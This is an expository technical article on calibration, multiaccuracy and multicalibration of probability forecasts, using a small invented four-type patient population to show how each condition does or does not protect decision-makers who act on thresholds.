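# Calibration, Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration: What Makes One Predictor Usable for Many Decisions

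## One forecast, many decisions: the setting and the two conditions

A forecaster issues one probability for each case, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack or the chance of rain tomorrow, and other people decide how to act on it. Calibration and multiaccuracy are two conditions on such forecasts. A forecast is calibrated when, among all the cases that receive a prediction of 30 percent, the outcome occurs 30 percent of the time, and likewise at every other prediction. It is multiaccurate when its errors are uncorrelated with every feature or group in a chosen set, so that, for instance, the average forecast for smokers matches the rate at which smokers fall ill. The two conditions matter together because the people who use a forecast differ in how much each kind of mistake would harm them, and the forecaster seldom knows these differences.

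### Predictions, losses and best responses

A *predictor* is a function $p$ that maps the features $x$ of a case to a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a yes/no outcome $y$ will be yes ($y=1$) rather than no ($y=0$). The features are all the information available to the predictor. The *true probability* $p^*(x)$ is the fraction of cases with exactly the features $x$ for which $y=1$. Statisticians also call $p^*$ the Bayes-optimal predictor.

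Nobody can observe $p^*$, because the data contain only outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). With more than a handful of features, hardly any two patients are alike, so we can't estimate $p^*$ by counting outcomes among identical patients. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define the true probability as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm, so a hospital that has run a blood test and one that has not can have different true probabilities for the same person. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, was more sceptical. He doubted that anyone could meaningfully pick out a set of days "identical in all relevant respects", or that two forecasters would agree on the set. This doubt has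 little effect on the mathematics, where $p^*$ is an average over a population, but it is a problem when someone reads $p^*(x)$ as a fact about one patient.

A *loss* $\ell(y,a)$ is a number for how bad action $a$ is when the outcome is $y$. Someone who takes the forecast at face value picks the *best response*, the action that would minimise expected loss if the stated probability were correct:

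$$k_\ell(p) = \arg\min_a \; \big[\, p\,\ell(1,a) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,a) \,\big].$$

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from the observation that if $p$ were equal to $p^*$, best responses to it would be optimal for every loss at once. This is because they would minimise the expected loss separately at each $x$, and no rule from features to actions can do better. Real forecasts are imperfect, so the question is which errors a decision-maker can tolerate.

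### The threshold rule

Most of the examples below use one simple loss. A treatment costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1, and prevents a harm that costs 1. Treating a patient costs $c$ whatever would have happened. Not treating costs 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, which is an expected cost of $p(x)$ if the forecast is right. The best response is therefore to treat when

$$p(x) > c.$$

Meteorologists have the same rule in their cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to Ångström's work in 1922. If protection costs $C$ and the unprotected loss is $L$, a user should act when the probability exceeds $C/L$, so setting the harm to 1 only fixes the unit of measurement. The rule assumes that the treatment always works. If it prevents only a fraction $e$ of the harm, the threshold rises to $c/e$. The rule also assumes that costs can be expressed as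 numbers and that the user cares only about the long-run average, two simplifications that Richardson acknowledges.

The best action for a given probability depends on the loss. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 0.1 only on dry days, and getting caught in the rain without it incurs a loss of 0.9, so it is better to carry the umbrella when $p$ is above 0.1. If the action is itself a number $a$ and the loss is the squared error $(y-a)^2$, the best response is to report $p$ unchanged. With the absolute error $|y-a|$, the best response is 0 when $p$ is below one half and 1 when it is above.

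A risk forecast lets people with different treatment thresholds make different decisions. If a patient's risk is 0.3, someone whose threshold is 0.25 should treat, and someone whose threshold is 0.4 should not. A yes/no label has one threshold built in, so it suits people whose own threshold is close to that one.

Richardson measured this for five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes/no forecast gave users with a cost ratio near 0.3 up to 40 percent of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probabilities from the weather centre's ensemble, a set of many model runs, did better for all users when each applied the appropriate threshold. Part of that gain must come from the extra runs rather than the probability format.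 But when Richardson imposed one common threshold on the same ensemble, the benefit again shrank to a limited range of users. The few cost ratios that economists and meteorologists have worked out for real users are low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Those decisions depend on other kinds of weather, so the comparison is loose, but all these ratios are below 0.2, where the yes/no rain forecast had no value.

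In medicine, too, one forecast can guide more than one decision. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises an American cholesterol guideline that ties several actions to one estimate of a person's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. The guideline considers a statin reasonable from 3 percent after a discussion with the patient, recommends treatment from 5 percent, and recommends a high-intensity statin from 10 percent. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) gives a threshold of 7.5 percent for starting drugs in mild hypertension, but this applies to total cardiovascular disease, a different outcome that needs its own forecast. Even for one outcome and one drug, the threshold is not fixed. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the trade-off between treating a healthy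 person and missing a sick one as subjective, varying from clinician to clinician and patient to patient.

### Two kinds of test on the residual

The *residual* of a case is the outcome minus the prediction, $y-p(x)$. A single residual is very little evidence of how good a forecast was, since any forecast of 0.3 has a residual of either 0.7 or −0.3. We can detect errors only by averaging residuals over many cases.

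Suppose first that $p$ equals $p^*$. Then the residual averages zero among cases with the same features, and it still averages zero after multiplication by any function $w(x)$, because $w$ is constant among those cases. A *test* is a function of this kind with values between −1 and 1. A predictor passes it when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,(y-p(x))\big] \approx 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the population. The true probability passes every test, and essentially nothing else does. Given any other $p$, take the function that equals +1 where $p^*$ is above $p$ and −1 elsewhere: the average product is then exactly the mean distance between $p$ and $p^*$. Unfortunately nobody can run every test. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, note that passing them all would mean learning the outcomes exactly, which is impossible from a small sample. A forecaster has to settle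 for a smaller set, and the two conditions correspond to two ways of choosing it.

**Calibration** uses tests that depend on the prediction alone, $h(p(x))$. Passing all of them means that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] = v \quad \text{for every prediction } v.$$

In words: within each *level set*, the cases that receive the same prediction, the outcome occurs as often as predicted. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which takes the gap between prediction and frequency in each level set and averages it over the population:

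$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)\,]-p(x)\,\Big| \;=\; \max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(p(x))\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

The maximum runs over all functions $h$ with values between −1 and 1. Gopalan and Hu prove the second equality by writing down the worst test, which is +1 on level sets where the outcome is more frequent than predicted and −1 where it is less frequent. Each gap then enters with a positive sign, and the total is the ECE. (The measure has defects as a guide to practice, which come up under the cost of miscalibration.)

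**Multiaccuracy** uses tests that depend on the features. The forecaster fixes a class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions $c(x)$ in advance, and the condition with tolerance $\alpha$ is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

$c(x)$ always denotes a test, and $c$ without an argument denotes the cost of treatment. The simplest tests are groups, with $c(x)=1$ for members and 0 for everyone else. The average product is then the gap between the group's outcome rate and its average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the population. The condition therefore allows large errors for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the average prediction for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population may be wrong by 50 percentage points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by averaging within the group, which requires them to set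 a minimum group size. Groups may overlap, and they need not be ones that anybody thought to protect. Kim and colleagues give the example of all groups that four features can define together, such as race, gender and two others. A test can also take intermediate values, like age rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A calibration test weights patients only by their prediction, while a multiaccuracy test weights them only by their features. Changing the predictor changes its level sets, and therefore the calibration tests, but not the class $\mathcal{C}$, and this difference matters for learning. The two conditions together are called *calibrated multiaccuracy*. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) measures the combined error as the larger of the two errors. Multicalibration, a stronger condition covered in its own section below, uses tests that depend jointly on features and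 prediction.

### Where the conditions came from

Calibration developed in weather forecasting. By the 1970s American meteorologists routinely issued forecasts such as a 30 percent chance of rain in Denver, and people wanted to know how to evaluate them. Dawid's article defines calibration, or reliability, by taking the days in a long sequence on which the forecast was close to some value and comparing that value with the proportion of those days on which it rained. Dawid cites evidence from Murphy and Winkler that experienced weather forecasters were fairly well calibrated.

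The article's main theorem is that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent (consistent with the laws of probability) must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated. Its set-up is more general than calibration. One can select days by any rule that uses only what was known beforehand, then compare the average forecast on those days with the frequency of rain. Selecting days by the forecast itself gives the test for calibration. Dawid also considers selecting only the trials that follow an occurrence of the event, which in this report's terms is a test on a feature.

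Multiaccuracy came out of work on fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worried about a lender whose algorithm is tuned mainly for the profitable part of the population and assigns everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repayment, including those who would repay. Their paper is mainly about multicalibration, but it also covers multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that it calls multi-"accurate in expectation". Kim and colleagues gave multiaccuracy its present name and made it a goal in its own right. They also used it to audit finished predictors, by training an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the residuals and checking whether it succeeds.

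The mathematics was already known in complexity theory. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) had proved that for any function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and any family of tests, there is a fairly simple function $h$ whose average product with every test is within $\varepsilon$ of that of $g$. When $g$ is $p^*$ and $h$ is $p$, this is multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) state this equivalence explicitly in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe their own result on the weaker condition as a restatement of the 2009 proof. A multiaccurate predictor of modest size therefore exists however complex the true probabilities are.

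### A population of four types

Readers can check the later claims by hand using a small invented population. Each patient has two yes/no features, so there are four types of patient, and each type makes up a quarter of the population. Two digits name each type, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so type 10 has the first feature but not the second.

| Type | True risk | Lowest expected loss at $c=0.25$ | Lowest expected loss at $c=0.4$ |
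|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

The base rate, the overall frequency of the harm, is 3/8. Someone who knew the true risks would treat only types 01 and 10 at either value of $c$, for an average loss of 0.125 at $c=0.25$ and 0.2 at $c=0.4$. No predictor can do better. Without a forecast, the better blanket policy is to treat everyone at $c=0.25$, for an average loss of 0.25, and no one at $c=0.4$, for an average loss of 0.375.

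The tests for multiaccuracy are the four groups defined by the value of a single feature. The average risk is 1/4 for patients without the first feature and 1/2 for those with it. For the second feature, it is 1/2 for patients without it and 1/4 for those with it. None of these averages shows that the second feature raises the risk of patients who lack the first and removes the risk of patients who have it.

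A clinic that records only the first feature might predict 0.2 for patients without it and 0.5 for patients with it. The first prediction is 0.05 too low for half the patients and the second is right, so the ECE is 0.025. The multiaccuracy error is 0.075, three times as large, because patients without the second feature, who make up half the population, fall ill at a rate of 0.5 but have an average prediction of 0.35. At both costs, the threshold rule has the clinic treat types 10 and 11, which leaves type 01 untreated and gives type 11 a treatment it does not need. The average loss is 0.325 at $c=0.4$, slightly better than treating nobody, and 0.25 at $c=0.25$, the same as treating everyone without using the forecast.

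## What calibration guarantees a decision-maker, and what it leaves out

Anyone who acts on a calibrated forecast gets two guarantees, whatever their loss function. Their average loss will equal what the forecast implied, and no other rule based on the forecast alone would have made it lower. Both guarantees follow from one line of algebra, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call them "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

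### The proof

Take any rule $k$ that assigns an action $k(v)$ to each prediction $v$, and let $f(v)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid p(x)=v]$ be the outcome frequency in the level set of $v$. Everyone in a level set gets the same action, so the average loss there depends on the outcomes only through their frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k(p(x)))\big]=\sum_v \Pr[p(x)=v]\,\Big[f(v)\,\ell(1,k(v))+(1-f(v))\,\ell(0,k(v))\Big].$$

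Under calibration, $f(v)=v$. The bracket is then the expected loss that a user would calculate by taking the forecast at face value, so the calculated and actual average losses agree for every rule $k$, even a bad one. The best response minimises the bracket at each $v$ separately, so changing the action at any prediction can't lower the average loss. A decision-maker who uses it therefore has zero *swap regret*, which is the loss they could have avoided by consistently replacing the action taken at each prediction with another. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves the same for outcomes with more than two possible values, provided the outcome frequencies match the whole predicted distribution.

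This proof does not use the true probabilities $p^*(x)$. If half the patients with a forecast of 1/4 have a true risk of 0 and the other half a true risk of 1/2, the guarantees hold just as they would if everyone's risk were 1/4. As Simeone points out, the best response is therefore optimal only on average, not for each case. It is also optimal only among rules that use nothing but the forecast, so a doctor who has examined the patient may be able to do better.

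The clinic in the four-type population is not calibrated, because it predicts 0.2 where the actual rate is 0.25. At $c=0.4$, its forecasts imply an average loss of 0.3, from 0.4 for each patient it treats and 0.2 for each patient it doesn't, but the actual average loss is 0.325. At $c=0.22$, it also makes the wrong decision for patients without the first feature. It leaves them untreated, at an average loss of 0.25, when treating them would reduce that loss to 0.22. Replacing the prediction 0.2 with 0.25 fixes both problems.

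The converse also holds. If $f(v)$ differs from $v$ at some prediction, a user whose treatment cost $c$ lies between the two takes the wrong action for everyone in that level set and loses $|f(v) - c|$ on each person. So a forecast gives every user zero swap regret only if it is exactly calibrated, a result that Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues trace to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work. Real forecasts are never exactly calibrated, and how much users lose from a small departure depends on how one measures that departure.

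### A calibrated forecast that says nothing

If every patient in the four-type population receives the same forecast, the base rate of 3/8, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because its only level set is the whole population, where the outcome frequency is 3/8. At $c=0.4$ the best response is to treat nobody, which gives an average loss of 0.375. This equals the loss the forecast implied, and no other decision rule based on the forecast alone could reduce it.

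The clinic does better by treating only the patients who have the first feature. It then incurs the treatment cost of 0.4 for half the population, and a quarter of the other half suffer harm, so the average loss is $0.2+0.125=0.325$. This rule beats the best response to the constant forecast at every treatment cost between 1/4 and 1/2, and its advantage is largest at 3/8, where it is 0.0625 per patient. Zero swap regret does not rule this out, because it compares the best response only with rules based on the forecast alone, and the constant forecast contains no information about the first feature.

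*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts 100 percent on the rainy days and 0 percent on the dry ones, and another predicts 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated in the long run. The paper also cites Foster and Vohra's theorem that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, but must randomise the forecasts to do so. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration is a poor test of expertise but still a useful property of a forecast.

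### Squared error and its parts

Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the average squared error $(y-p(x))^2$, which forecasters call the Brier score. It splits into parts, and calibration controls only one of them. In a level set with prediction $v$ and outcome frequency $f$, the average squared error is

$$f(1-v)^2+(1-f)v^2=(v-f)^2+f(1-f).$$

The term $(v-f)^2$ is the squared gap between prediction and frequency, and $f(1-f)$ is the variance of the outcomes within the level set. Write $\bar y$ for the base rate. Averaged over the population, $f(1-f)$ equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of $f$ across level sets, so

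$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-f(p(x)))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(p(x))\big)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

The calibration error here averages squared gaps, whereas the ECE averages absolute gaps. The outcome variance is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures how much the outcome frequency varies across level sets, so a constant forecast, which has only one level set, has zero resolution.

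In the four-type population the outcome variance is 0.2344, and five forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared error | Average loss at $c=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 or 0.5, by first feature | 0.0013 | 0.0156 | 0.2200 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 or 0.5, by first feature | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.2188 | 0.325 |
| 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 where the true risk is 0, 1/2 or 1 | 0.0075 | 0.1719 | 0.0700 | 0.2 |
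| True risks | 0 | 0.1719 | 0.0625 | 0.2 |

The forecast that takes the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is the worst calibrated of the five. But whatever their treatment cost, no user does worse with it than with the perfectly calibrated constant forecast, and most do better.

Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting the days into bins and putting a number on each bin. Changing the numbers affects only the calibration error. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, correcting the 70 to 40 in hindsight reduces the squared error by exactly the calibration error. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can achieve nearly the same improvement in real time by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. But changing the numbers cannot separate rainy days from dry ones in the same bin. Good sorting is also of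 little use to someone who trusts bad numbers. A forecaster who announces 0 percent before every rainy day and 100 percent before every dry one sorts the days perfectly, and so has the highest possible resolution, but a user who believes these forecasts will always do the wrong thing.

People can become better calibrated without getting much better at telling cases apart. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was of a type associated with cancer. One group practised with an AI model that displayed cautious probabilities, and they mostly learned to give less extreme ones themselves. When they later worked without the AI, their calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution had risen by only 0.010, from 0.058 out of a maximum of 0.25, which was not clearly more than in the groups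 that saw other displays.

### Refinement: when one calibrated forecast is better for everyone

A ranking of forecasts by squared error need not suit a user with a different loss. In the early 1980s DeGroot and Fienberg proposed *refinement*, a comparison that does not depend on the loss. Bröcker (2008) explains it in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. A calibrated forecast is at least as refined as another if someone who sees only the first can use random draws to produce an imitation of the second that has the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the original.

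For example, someone who knows the true risks in the four-type population can imitate the calibrated first-feature forecast. They announce 1/4 when the true risk is 1/2, announce 1/2 when it is 1, and toss a coin between the two when it is 0. Half of the people who hear 1/4 then have a true risk of 0 and half have a true risk of 1/2, so they fall ill at a rate of 1/4, which matches the forecast. Anyone who can imitate a forecast can also imitate every decision based on it, so the more refined forecast is at least as good for every user. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells DeGroot and Fienberg's story of two calibrated weathermen at opposite ends of this order. The least refined forecast is the constant base rate, and the most refined is always 0 or 1 and always right.

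For many pairs of forecasts, neither can be used to imitate the other, so neither is more refined. Bröcker extends the decomposition from squared error to every *strictly proper* score, meaning one that a forecaster optimises only by reporting the true probability. He shows that a more refined forecast never has lower resolution on any of these scores. When neither forecast is more refined, the ranking can depend on the score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example with a base rate of 1/2. System A predicts 0 for a sixth of the cases, 1/2 for two thirds and 1 for the other sixth. System B predicts about 0.21 for half the cases and 0.79 for the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a resolution of exactly 1/12. Compared with treating nobody, A saves 0.292 per case at a treatment cost of 1/4 and B saves 0.269. At a cost of 1/2, A saves only 0.083 and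 B saves 0.144, because most of A's forecasts are exactly 1/2, where treating and not treating have the same expected loss.

For yes/no outcomes, if one calibrated forecast saves at least as much as another at every treatment threshold between 0 and 1, it is at least as good for every loss. Economists call this *Blackwell dominance*, after David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) studies what forecast, more informative in this sense, one can build and certify from the observed forecasts of several experts.

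### Comparing forecasts that may be miscalibrated

A company choosing between two models usually has two miscalibrated forecasts, and neither is a corrected version of the other. Blackwell's order does not apply to them. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the *informativeness gap* of one forecast over another as the largest advantage in average payoff that its users can have, when everybody takes the forecasts at face value. The maximum runs over all decision problems in which the outcome changes the payoff of any one action by at most 1. Feng and colleagues prove that thresholds are enough here too. If $L_c(p)$ is the average loss of someone who treats when $p(x)>c$, their formula amounts to

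$$\mathrm{gap}(p \text{ over } q)=2\max_{0\le c\le 1}\big[L_c(q)-L_c(p)\big].$$

The factor 2 comes from their normalisation, which allows stakes twice as high as in the treatment example. The gap depends on which forecast is compared with which, and it can be positive in both directions. The clinic's forecast of 0.2 or 0.5 has a gap of 0.125 over the constant 3/8, because of users with costs around 3/8. The constant has a gap of 0.05 over the clinic's forecast, because the clinic's underestimate misleads users with costs just above 0.2. When both gaps are small, the choice hardly matters. When only one is small, the forecast with the larger gap is the safe choice. Estimating the gap to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ forecast-outcome pairs from each model, since it doesn't require estimating the outcome frequency at every prediction.

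Feng and colleagues tried this on four language models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus) that forecast ten kinds of event involving rain and Bitcoin's price. One model rarely dominated another exactly. But in more than 80 percent of the 60 comparisons, the smaller of the two gaps was at most 0.05, which means that one of the two models was never much worse than the other. For rain on a single day, Gemini had the better squared error (0.232 against 0.252) and Qwen the slightly better ECE (0.358 against 0.365). The gap was 0.215 in Gemini's favour and 0.082 in Qwen's, and Feng and colleagues prefer Gemini.

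That preference depends on which users matter. Gemini's largest advantage was at a threshold of 0.65, but Qwen forecast better at thresholds below about one half. A provider with customers like Richardson's fruit growers, whose cost ratios were far below one half, might well choose Qwen. The maximum over all thresholds is a sensible summary only for someone who knows nothing about the users.

The experiments also showed that attempts to improve calibration can make a forecast less useful. Feng and colleagues applied six standard recalibration methods, fitting each on 45 percent of the data and testing on the rest. After temperature scaling, which makes all forecasts more or less extreme by adjusting one number, the original forecast had a gap of more than 0.05 over the recalibrated one in nearly half the cases. After histogram binning, which groups similar forecasts and gives each group one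 value, the same was true in roughly 30 percent. Binning can merge cases that a user needed to tell apart. Temperature scaling keeps different forecasts different, so it must do harm by moving some of them to the wrong side of a user's threshold.

### Errors that cancel between groups

All these comparisons, like calibration itself, use averages over the whole population. Gopalan and Hu warn that a forecast can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for patients with a particular medical history. Such errors can be very large. Suppose that everyone gets a forecast of 0.1, that 5 percent of people have a history that puts their actual rate at 0.48, and that the rest fall ill at a rate of 0.08. The overall rate is $0.05\times0.48+0.95\times0.08=0.1$, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. It is 2 percentage points too high for the large group and 38 points too low for the small one, but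 these errors cancel in the average. At a treatment cost of 0.2, the best response to the forecast leaves everyone untreated, including the small group, whose risk is more than twice the threshold.

Forecasts that do distinguish between patients can have the same fault. The calibrated first-feature forecast averages 3/8 both for patients without the second feature, who fall ill at a rate of 1/2, and for patients with it, who fall ill at a rate of 1/4. These errors are equal and opposite, and they also cancel within each level set. Among patients with a forecast of 1/2, for example, type 10 always falls ill and type 11 never does. No test can reveal this from forecasts and outcomes alone, without the features, because both types get the same forecast.

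## What multiaccuracy guarantees, and what it leaves out

Multiaccuracy detects errors that cancel between groups. If everyone gets a forecast of 0.1, and that is 38 percentage points too low for the 5 percent of people with a particular medical history, then the product of the test for that history and the residual averages $0.05\times0.38=0.019$. The forecast therefore fails at any tolerance below 0.019. But a forecast can have the right average in every tested group and still lead its users to worse decisions than they would make without it.

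### The projection view

Among patients with the same features, the residual averages $p^*(x)-p(x)$. With zero tolerance, multiaccuracy therefore requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\big]=0\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

We can treat functions of the features as vectors, with $\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]$ as the inner product of $f$ and $g$. The condition then means that the error $p^*-p$ is at right angles to every test, and so to the *span* of the tests, which is the set of all sums of multiples of the tests. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, express this by saying that $p$ and $p^*$ have the same projection onto the span. The projection is the combination of tests closest to $p^*$ in average squared distance. The rest of $p$ can be anything that keeps the predictions between 0 and 1.

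In the four-type population, the span of the four group tests contains the forecasts that start from a base value and add one fixed amount for each feature. That leaves three numbers to choose, whereas a forecast for four types has four. The one remaining direction is the pattern −1, +1, +1, −1 over types 00, 01, 10 and 11, which sums to zero in each of the four groups. Every multiaccurate forecast for this population therefore has the form

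$$\tfrac38-t,\qquad \tfrac18+t,\qquad \tfrac58+t,\qquad \tfrac38-t,$$

where $t$ lies between −1/8 and 3/8. The true risks correspond to $t=3/8$, and multiaccuracy does not favour that value over any other.

Each of these forecasts correctly implies that a quarter of the patients without the first feature will fall ill, and half of those with it. A health service could therefore use any of them to calculate the average loss from treating everyone who has the first feature. But using the individual predictions to decide whom to treat can lead to mistakes.

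### Why ordinary regression is multiaccurate

Forecasters often get multiaccuracy without aiming for it. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of tests, $p(x)=\sum_j w_j c_j(x)$, and we choose the weights to minimise the average squared error. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_j(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]=0.$$

This is the multiaccuracy condition for $c_j$. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that many predictors may satisfy the condition, but only the one given by least squares is a linear combination of the tests. In the four-type population, that predictor is the forecast with $t=0$.

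Least squares can produce predictions that are not probabilities. Suppose that patients of type 11 always fall ill and no others do. The least-squares forecast is then −1/4 for type 00, 1/4 for types 01 and 10, and 3/4 for type 11. Truncating the forecast by raising −1/4 to 0 brings it closer to the truth, but the average prediction for patients without the first feature rises from 0 to 1/8, although none of them falls ill. Gopalan and colleagues note that truncation always has this risk. To fix this, they alternate between truncating the forecast and running least squares on the new residuals, which converges to a multiaccurate forecast with values between 0 and 1.

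Logistic regression avoids the problem by predicting $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-h(x)})$, which is always between 0 and 1, where $h(x)=\sum_j w_jc_j(x)$. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{h})-yh$, whose derivative with respect to $h$ is $p-y$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $w_j$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[c_j(x)(p(x)-y)]$. This is zero for every $j$ at the minimum, so the predictor is again multiaccurate.

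Practitioners often add an $\ell_1$ penalty, $\alpha\sum_j|w_j|$, to discourage large weights. Changing a weight changes the penalty at a rate of at most $\alpha$. At the optimum, this has to balance the change in the average loss, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[c_j(x)\,(y-p(x))]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } j.$$

The penalty strength is thus the tolerance of the multiaccuracy guarantee, and every test with a non-zero weight is exactly at that tolerance. These equations hold for the data used in the fit, and they carry over to the population only when there are enough cases relative to the number of tests.

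### A multiaccurate forecast that does harm

The table compares three multiaccurate forecasts for the four-type population.

| | True risks ($t=3/8$) | Least squares ($t=0$) | Lowest possible $t$ (−1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 00 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Type 01 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Type 10 | 1 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Type 11 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Average loss at $c=0.25$ | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Average loss at $c=0.4$ | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.425 |

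At $c=0.25$, someone who acts on the least-squares forecast treats types 00, 10 and 11, which contributes $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$ to the average loss. Type 01 goes untreated and half the people of that type fall ill, which adds 0.125. The total of 0.3125 is worse than the 0.25 from treating everyone. The forecast gives type 01 the lowest risk, although only type 10 has a higher actual risk. Unpenalized logistic regression predicts about 0.36, 0.14, 0.64 and 0.36 for types 00, 01, 10 and 11, which leads to the same decisions.

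*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) gives an example with the same two features and four groups, in which least squares and logistic regression both produce predictions that correlate negatively with the outcome within one group. The same happens here among patients without the first feature, where the forecast ranks type 00 above type 01 even though type 00 never falls ill.

Comparing squared errors would not have revealed the problem to the user. The least-squares forecast has a squared error of 0.2031, lower than the 0.2188 of the calibrated first-feature forecast, even though the calibrated forecast never leads to a higher loss than a blanket policy. At $c=0.4$ the least-squares forecast also has a much lower average loss, 0.225 against 0.325, but it harms users with lower thresholds.

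The least-squares forecast passes one calibration test, which is that its residual is uncorrelated with its predictions. This holds because the predictions are a linear combination of the multiaccuracy tests, and *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) calls the property self-orthogonality. But the outcome frequency still differs from the prediction by 3/8 in every level set, so the ECE is 0.375.

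In this case the predictions distinguish types with different true risks, but their values are wrong. Replacing 3/8 with 0, 1/8 with 1/2 and 5/8 with 1 recovers the true risks. With $t=-1/8$, no such replacement works, because types 00, 10 and 11 all get the same prediction.

### When no relabelling can help

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate forecast may contain no usable information, even when a simple rule can predict the outcome. They measure a rule $r$, with values between −1 and 1, by its correlation with the outcome, $\mathbb{E}[r(x)(2y-1)]$. For a rule that answers only +1 (yes) or −1 (no), this is the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so tossing a coin scores 0 and a rule that is right three quarters of the time scores 1/2.

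In their construction, each patient has each of three symptoms independently with probability 1/2, and falls ill exactly when at least two are present. The tests are all functions of the first two symptoms. The forecast follows the same majority rule, except that it counts the third symptom as present when it is absent and as absent when it is present.

| First two symptoms | Third symptom | Share of patients | Outcome | Forecast |
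|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Either | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Either | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | Present | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one | Absent | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

For every combination of the first two symptoms, the average forecast equals the average outcome, so the forecast is exactly multiaccurate. But patients with a forecast of 1 are an even mixture of the first and last rows, and half of them fall ill. Half of the patients with a forecast of 0 also fall ill. Because the illness rate is the same at each forecast value, no function of the forecast correlates with the outcome.

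The first symptom alone predicts the outcome correctly for three quarters of patients. At $c=1/2$, treating only the patients with this symptom gives an average loss of 0.375. Any decision rule based on the forecast gives 0.5, the same as treating everyone or no one.

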